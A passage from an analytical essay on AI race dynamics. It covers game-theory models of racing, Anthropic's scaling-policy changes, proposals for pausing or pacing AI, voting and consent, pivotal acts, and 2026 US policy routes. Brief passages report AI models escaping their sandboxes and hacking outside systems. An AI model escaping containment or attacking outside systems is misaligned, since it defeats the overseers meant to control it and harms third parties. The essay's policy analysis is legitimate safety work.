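follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the values of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

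Suppose that *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and the chance of failure is 20%. The leader then expects to lose 130 units and the follower 200. Each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. The suicide region here runs from 12.5 to 262.5. If *D* were 10,000, the lower end would stay where it is and the upper end would rise to about 2,500. (Two of the proofs in the May 2026 draft contain slips, a wrong condition for when the region exists and a reversed sign, but neither changes these results.)

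The step to check is the follower's payoff. It includes the full risk of catastrophe because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys straight away, at the same level of risk. Let the other player deploy with probability *q* instead, with a payoff of 0 if nobody does. A player should then deploy only if

*πV* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

The size of the catastrophe stops affecting the choice only when *q* is exactly 1. With the figures above, deploying is better if *q* is above 65%, but if *D* is 10,000, *q* has to be above 96.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a player who thinks there is a reasonable chance the other will hold back.

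Tan's comparison with nuclear war supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a side that does not strike first survives, so holding back has a payoff of roughly 0 and a larger catastrophe makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they describe players who have yet to choose whether to race, whereas in his model the race is already under way. The disagreement is therefore about whether each side's decision still depends on the other's.

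The cancellation also requires both players' systems to be equally safe. If a player thinks its own is safer, leading gains an extra term, *D* × (*π* for itself − *π* for the rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With success rates of 95% and 90% and a *D* of 1,000, the premium is 50 units, more than the cost of deployment. That player would deploy first even if its system were worth nothing, to keep the rival from doing so. The people who fear AI most and trust their rivals least then have the strongest reason to hurry. As in the running example, hurrying makes sense only if going first stops the rival.

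Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A developer could post a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To align both players' interests, the sum would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller sum would still help. The winner could also agree to share the prize. With the figures above, the follower would need about 49% of it. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from a working system, but to provoke a sprint near the end, when the side that is behind learns it is about to lose. Armstrong and colleagues found the same danger when competitors know that a race is close.

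Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. In 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after a model escaped from its sandbox. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction, though OpenAI stayed in the race.

Ord's unpublished paper *AI races* is more optimistic about companies. It argues that they are unlikely to settle on very low levels of safety because other arrangements, such as drawing lots over who drops out, would be better for all of them. Both companies in the suicide region would gain from such a deal, but they would need a way to enforce it.

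### Anthropic's change of policy

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the promise that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels", and would have to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced this promise with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list alone, mainly because the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections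 would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. Its fixed capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards that the old policy might require could also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The company cited a RAND study, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help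 from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. In place of the promise, it now publishes safety goals that it grades itself against, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

The argument about rivals depends on how much Anthropic can influence them. Suppose that in the running example the rival is certain to launch, whatever the laboratory does. If the laboratory stays out, the outcome is worth −19 units. If it also launches its own system, and its presence at the frontier lowers the rival's risk from 10% to *x*, the outcome is worth 45 − 1,045*x*. Launching is better only if *x* is below about 6%, so the laboratory would have to remove roughly two fifths of its rival's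 risk to make up for the risk it adds.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first one, and the ideas behind these policies informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". But the other companies adopted their policies while Anthropic's still contained the unconditional promise, so this does not show that Anthropic had to drop the promise to keep its influence.

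Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic draws others into that race as well as into a race on safety. He argues that this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can lead on safety, though with less effect, without leading on capability.

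GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, cautiously sides with the company in its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The running example supports both points. If rivals believe a promise to pause, they think they are less likely to be overtaken, which gives them more room to test, but a promise they don't believe has no such effect.

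### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July 8, retains three commitments from Version 3.0 that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress.

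| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
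| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In terms of the running example, Anthropic promises to wait when *q* is close to 0, and to match its rivals when their systems are safe. Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor, the case that people worried about a race fear most. The promises also don't cover many uncertain cases, because the evidence has to be "clear" or "strong", and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

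In April the company added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover, and described this as mostly a clarification. A rival cannot rely on a promise to consider pausing, but the promise does allow for pauses like the one Anthropic began in November, when it postponed training its next model although none of the three commitments seems to have required it.

### Amodei's plan to slow everyone

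If waiting alone would be too damaging for one company, it can try to get the others to wait too. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, on condition that the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it.

In September Amodei set out a plan with three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each company acts on its own to give roughly the access of an employee to outside evaluators, who can then check its safety practices and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once and has since begun working with such evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, though some of these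 agreements would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The order makes sense given the race models. Outside evaluators let a company show its rivals that it is keeping its word, which lowers the *q* each company assigns to the others. The evaluators would help less if they also revealed exactly how close each company was to winning.

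The November essay outlines legislation for the second step. Its most specific proposal would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After developing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, accept testing and evaluators, and hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

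Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research how to make later models more capable. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the essay, the company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to such work and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

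In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

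These are medians of very wide ranges. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay to training puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks that the driver needs to stop and that Amodei is proposing to slow to about 85.

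The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is what we would expect if companies consider what their rivals will do. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited three months after every new model would soon fall behind. A law that bound all of them would remove the fear of falling behind other American companies, but not the fear of falling behind China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland estimates a total delay of a few months, which would probably fit within that lead.

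Amodei rejects a general pause because he believes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first reason counts against a pause that excludes authoritarian states, but not against a joint pause that each side could verify. To reject a joint pause, he has to rely on the other two reasons and on his view that a pause is infeasible. The benefits count against any delay, including the one he proposes. His belief that companies can build AI safely matters most, because if he is right, a modest slowdown may be enough.

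Lifland disagrees on this point. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. This plan assumes that China's choice depends at least partly on what the United States does. If Tan is right that the other side will accelerate regardless, the opening pause would win no concession and use up some of the lead.

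### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom's three kinds of pause differ in their side effects and in how much they depend on rivals. Each can last longer than the one before but needs more people to cooperate.

| Kind of pause | How long it can last | Who has to cooperate | Who may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer spends its lead | Until a competitor catches up, at present a few months | Nobody else | Every competitor |
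| A government imposes a moratorium | As long as the government maintains it | Companies under its authority | Foreign developers, and its own military if exempt |
| States agree on a prohibition | Indefinitely, if they enforce it | Every state where developers could do the work | States that refuse to join, and secret projects |

A leader can pause safely while it is sure nobody can catch up, because *q* is then close to 0. Anthropic's first commitment about competitors describes a pause of this kind. Without a secure lead, a short test can still be worthwhile when a long one is not. Suppose the rival has an even chance of launching within a year, at a steady rate, and the laboratory could stop it by launching first. A year of testing is then worth only 24 units, compared with 45 for launching now. If the laboratory can run an equally good test in three months, the rival has about a 16%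 chance of launching in that time, and testing is worth about 60. Faster tests therefore help a laboratory in a race more than they help one with no rivals.

A leader may also be able to pause for longer than its lead lasts. Bostrom thinks that if the case for extra precautions is very clear, the competitor that catches up might agree to halt too, perhaps with some government encouragement.

A national moratorium stops domestic rivals from launching but not foreign ones, so its safe length depends on how far behind the foreign rivals are. Bostrom also considers a rule that would permit development once a system met set safety standards. This rule would not stop foreign rivals either. In theory it is better than a ban, because a company could end its own wait by doing the safety work, but he doubts that officials could write sensible standards precisely enough.

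Only an international agreement can provide the many years that Lifland thinks necessary, and it works only if states can detect cheating. Suppose two countries agree to a year of testing, but each would launch now if it thought the chance of the other launching secretly was above 26%. Inspections can be imperfect as long as they keep both countries' estimates of that chance below 26%. The limit falls to 11% if each believes that the other's secret system would carry a 20% risk.

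## Settling who may decide

Two countries can use inspections to check whether each is keeping an agreement, but someone has to make the agreement first. If five laboratories each decide alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which each laboratory would act alone less often, but the principle does not specify a method for achieving this.

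Even an arbitrary method of choosing who decides would work. If the tallest person able to take the step decided for all the others, the group would be no more inclined to act than that person is. But hardly anyone would accept such a rule, and it gives no protection if the tallest person judges badly. Methods that use everyone's judgement do better.

The table compares four methods for five laboratories in the running example, with the same spread of independent errors as before. At a 20% risk of catastrophe nobody should launch, and at 5% somebody should.

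| Who decides | Chance of a launch at 20% risk | Chance of no launch at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory, alone | 58% | Under 1% |
| One laboratory, chosen arbitrarily | 16% | 35% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 24% |
| All five, using the average of their estimates | 1% | 20% |

Compared with letting any laboratory act alone, a majority vote gains about 66 units at the higher risk and loses about 11 at the lower one. These figures assume that the laboratories' errors are independent. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all five, averaging lets through about 10% of the harmful launches instead of 1%, because it cannot remove shared errors.

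### What each method needs

Sharing evidence and reasons comes first, since it may end the disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. But real people start from different assumptions, and the sceptical and concerned forecasters who discussed AI risk for two months in 2023 barely moved towards each other. Actors may also not know who else could take the step, and some evidence may be dangerous to share, such as instructions for making a weapon. Full disclosure is also difficult for rival laboratories because it would show each of them how close the race is.

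Sharing also requires honest reports. A launch in the running example can be worth anything from −1,000 units to 100. If four laboratories honestly value it at 45 and a fifth reports −1,000 to hold the others back, the average is −164 and nobody launches.

If the laboratories vote, the fifth gets only one vote however much it exaggerates. Voters must accept the result but can keep their own opinions, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A vote fails if the losers ignore it or if people cannot agree on who may take part.

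Instead of setting up a vote, actors can defer to an existing institution, such as a law, a regulator or a professional custom. After two studies that some people thought might help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. Compliance was voluntary, but the agreement meant that a single editor no longer decided alone. Deference works badly where the institution is biased or its authority ends at a border. If every laboratory obeys only its own country's law, the country most in favour of launching decides for the world, and the unilateralist's curse recurs between countries.

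Under the last method, which needs no communication, an actor takes the step only if it expects that a majority of those able to take it would approve. This works as well as a real vote if everyone predicts the others correctly. But people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. If every laboratory assumed that the rest agreed with it, the chance of a harmful launch would still be 58%. The method helps as long as the most optimistic laboratory realises that it is unusually optimistic.

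### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its hazards together, though any of them could have carried on. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues use the case to show that actors can lift the unilateralist's curse by creating a procedure where none exists.

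Several things made the moratorium easier than a halt to AI would be. It lasted less than a year and had a clear purpose. Most of the researchers worked in universities on public grants, so the US National Institutes of Health could later make guidelines a condition of funding. Almost no industry yet depended on the technique. Biologists could also match their precautions to the danger, using sealed laboratories for the riskier experiments and bacteria too weak to survive outside. AI companies, by contrast, answer to investors, and no single funder can set conditions for all of them. The escapes of 2026 also suggest that these companies cannot yet reliably contain their systems.

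Most of the people at Asilomar were scientists, many of whom wanted to do the research. The public had a say later in at least one place, Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city council halted some of the experiments planned at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of local residents heard the arguments over several months and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The residents reached a usable decision without needing to be biologists, but they had time, expert witnesses and a hazard that the city could contain.

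### Who belongs in the vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among the actors able to take the step, who are usually easy to identify. They also give reasons to doubt this choice of voters, without settling the matter. If three actors could take a step and two of them favour it, while nearly all of the millions it would affect think it harmful, it seems wrong for the two to prevail. The vote would also leave out people who avoided the field because they thought it too dangerous.

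One alternative is to let everyone competent to judge take part in the decision. This makes good sense for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. But the decision also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefits, on which AI researchers have no special authority. A sensible division would have specialists estimate the risk and a wider public decide how much of it to accept. Somebody would still have to choose the specialists, and that choice could largely determine the estimate.

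There is also an argument for denying a vote to actors that could act alone and won't abide by the result. Suppose five nations could each carry out a project affecting the whole planet's climate. Four promise to abide by a vote, but the fifth wants to vote and will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth to influence the others without giving up anything itself, and excluding it might encourage nations to make the promise. But exclusion does not stop it from acting. If a group of careful AI companies denied a reckless competitor a vote, the competitor could still launch its system, and the group would still face the consequences.

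### Consent to a risk of death

The case for including everyone usually rests on consent. People may gamble with their own lives but normally need permission to gamble with someone else's, even at good odds. A launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone would expose about 8.2 billion people to that risk, and almost none of them have agreed to it. The expected number of deaths would be 410 million.

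Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the risk, fairness entitles her to share the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the chance of harm, especially where nobody could pay them afterwards, most clearly in the case of extinction. Even a smaller disaster might exceed what anyone could pay. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) recounts Anthropic's warning to investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the risk.

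The payment could be large. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine an economy so rich that 5% of its output would give everyone on earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. By simple arithmetic, the income alone would require a world economy more than 50 times its present size. They also caution that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful experiments.

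Receiving a share of the benefits is not the same as consenting, since some people would refuse the gamble whatever they were offered. But if every risk required everyone's consent, one person could ground every aircraft that flies over a city. Defenders of consent therefore need either a level of risk below which it is unnecessary or a substitute for unanimity. A launch with a 5% risk is far above any plausible exemption for everyday dangers, so the case for requiring consent to it still holds. Häggström's substitute for unanimity is a solid majority of the world's population, but the outvoted minority would not have consented and would have to accept the vote as fair instead.

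The main reply is that waiting also leads to deaths. If superintelligence would have saved many of the people who die in the meantime, whoever postpones it is making that choice for them without their consent.

This reply is stronger against a ban than against a laboratory's own decision to wait. A government that forbids every laboratory to launch prevents a rescue that others want to attempt, so it bears more responsibility for people who die waiting than a laboratory that doesn't offer a rescue it may not owe. In both cases, the reply also assumes that the rescue would probably work and would reach the people now dying.

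Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery fails on the question of consent. A patient who would otherwise die soon may reasonably accept a dangerous operation, but launching AI is like operating on every patient in the hospital at once, including the healthy ones and those who have refused. Waiting denies the operation to the patients who wanted it. Since neither choice can have everyone's consent, people need a procedure that they could accept before knowing which side would win. A fixed delay fits such a procedure better than a launch does because the losing side can ask for another vote when the delay ends, though this won't help people who die before then.

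### What polls have asked

In a United States poll conducted between September 24 and 28, 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast.

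Americans seem to prefer slowing AI to stopping it, which was the main finding of another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. The answer may change when pollsters name a more powerful kind of system. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study published in October in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These results are compatible, because a person can want slower progress on ordinary AI and no superintelligence at all. In the earlier poll, 64% also opposed superhuman AI until someone proved it safe.

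The exact share is less certain than the direction of opinion. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. That poll surveyed voters rather than adults, and the two polls may have used different wording.

None of this amounts to informed consent or refusal. Someone who answers "too fast" may fear losing work rather than extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed worried most about self-driving lorries. Pollsters would get closer to the real decision by asking about a trade-off, for instance whether people would accept a two-year delay in new medical treatments to cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%. The polls also covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk.

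In the September 24–28 poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% preferred the Republicans.

### Forcing everyone to stop

A vote cannot stop an actor who intends to ignore it. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that even if the first team to build a powerful system did so safely, a less careful team would soon build its own. Sharing the first team's safety methods would not be enough, since a single team that failed to use them could destroy the world. He concludes that the first team would need to perform a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system. The argument assumes that the team's lead is short, that its competitors will not stop voluntarily, and that governments will not stop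 them in time.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that somebody should be able to stabilise the world, perhaps through intensive surveillance or strict control of dangerous technology, but only if a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. But an actor planning a decisive act judges alone whether this condition holds, and if several actors have the means, the most alarmed will act first.

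In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a different objection, that planning such an act does harm well before anyone can carry it out. A company that intends to shut down every other AI project by force gives its competitors and their governments good reason to fear it. They become less willing to share safety research or accept its assurances, and more anxious to develop powerful AI first. Critch would rather developers helped the rest of the world recognise the danger and enforce rules against it, leaving the decision to institutions outside the company.

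The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this. A team that expects the winner to shut it down will regard losing as worse, which the model represents as greater enmity. When two teams' capabilities are public and may differ widely, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%.

Yudkowsky could accept those figures and still favour the act. Suppose twenty more launches will follow the first unless somebody prevents them, and each carries a 5% risk. Without a pivotal act, humanity survives the first launch and all the later ones about 28% of the time. If the plan to carry out a pivotal act raises the risk from the first launch to 42% but then always succeeds in stopping the rest, humanity survives 58% of the time. But if laws or a treaty would have stopped the later launches anyway, humanity would survive 77% of the time without the plan. The dispute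 is largely about whether we can rely on anyone else to stop the later launches, and whether a system powerful enough to stop them would remain under its builders' control. Yudkowsky and Soares have more recently proposed a treaty, under which states would be responsible for stopping them.

### Four routes in late 2026

By December 2026, people who wanted to slow or stop AI in the United States had tried four main routes.

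| Route | Who would decide | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The US government and any states that join it | No, it is a request |
| White House accord, September | The companies that signed | No, it is voluntary |
| Three bills in Congress | Mainly a regulator in the Commerce Department | Only if Congress passes one |
| Lawsuit, November | A California court | Only if the court orders a halt, and then only on the defendants |

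The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count later reached 1,171. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, want the option to buy time but do not call for an immediate slowdown. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, hopes the letter will create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. This would help, because a company is more likely to wait if it knows that its competitors' staff also see the danger.

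The White House accord asks companies for outside evaluators, board oversight, monitoring of their models, and an internal team to check that monitoring. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has since given developers until December 31 to hire their external auditors. The deadline adds pressure, but auditors who find a danger still report it to the company, which decides what to do.

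A news report from the day of the signing is an argument against leaving it there. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition had asked the Senate to let government, rather than the companies, set binding standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

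### Companies that write their own rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) applies the same objection to Amodei's plan to slow the industry. He grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any that get in its way. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom Anthropic invites have no such power. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff do, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If the industry pays them equally well, they depend on it. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

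David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attacked Amodei's November plan from the other side. Karpf wants the government to take more control of the rules, whereas Sacks was content to let companies police themselves and had welcomed the voluntary accord as proof that they were "accepting responsibility". According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

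Some evidence supports the charge. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it already is. The November plan fits the charge less well, because its compulsory wait after each much stronger model would slow the leading company most, and Anthropic is often in the lead. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to have someone else write and enforce it, but does not show that the rule is bad.

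### Congress and the courts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give government the power to decide, to different degrees. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

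The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities, or require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. These powers would not bind developers abroad, and they would leave much to the judgement of one person, the Commerce Secretary.

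In the lawsuit, four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups. Two of them, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, had signed the September letter asking the Senate for binding rules. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and quote the companies' leaders at length, including Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

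Unlike the other routes, a court case doesn't need the agreement of the companies, the president or Congress, and anyone with standing can bring one. This lets people outside the industry seek a halt, but it also resembles a unilateralist situation, because many groups could sue in many places and a halt might need only one alarmed plaintiff and one receptive judge. Appeals reduce that danger, and a court can lift its own order. The judge would also rule on whether the companies had broken a law about business practices, a narrower question than whether the world should accept the risk.

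Time may matter more than the differences between the bills. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.
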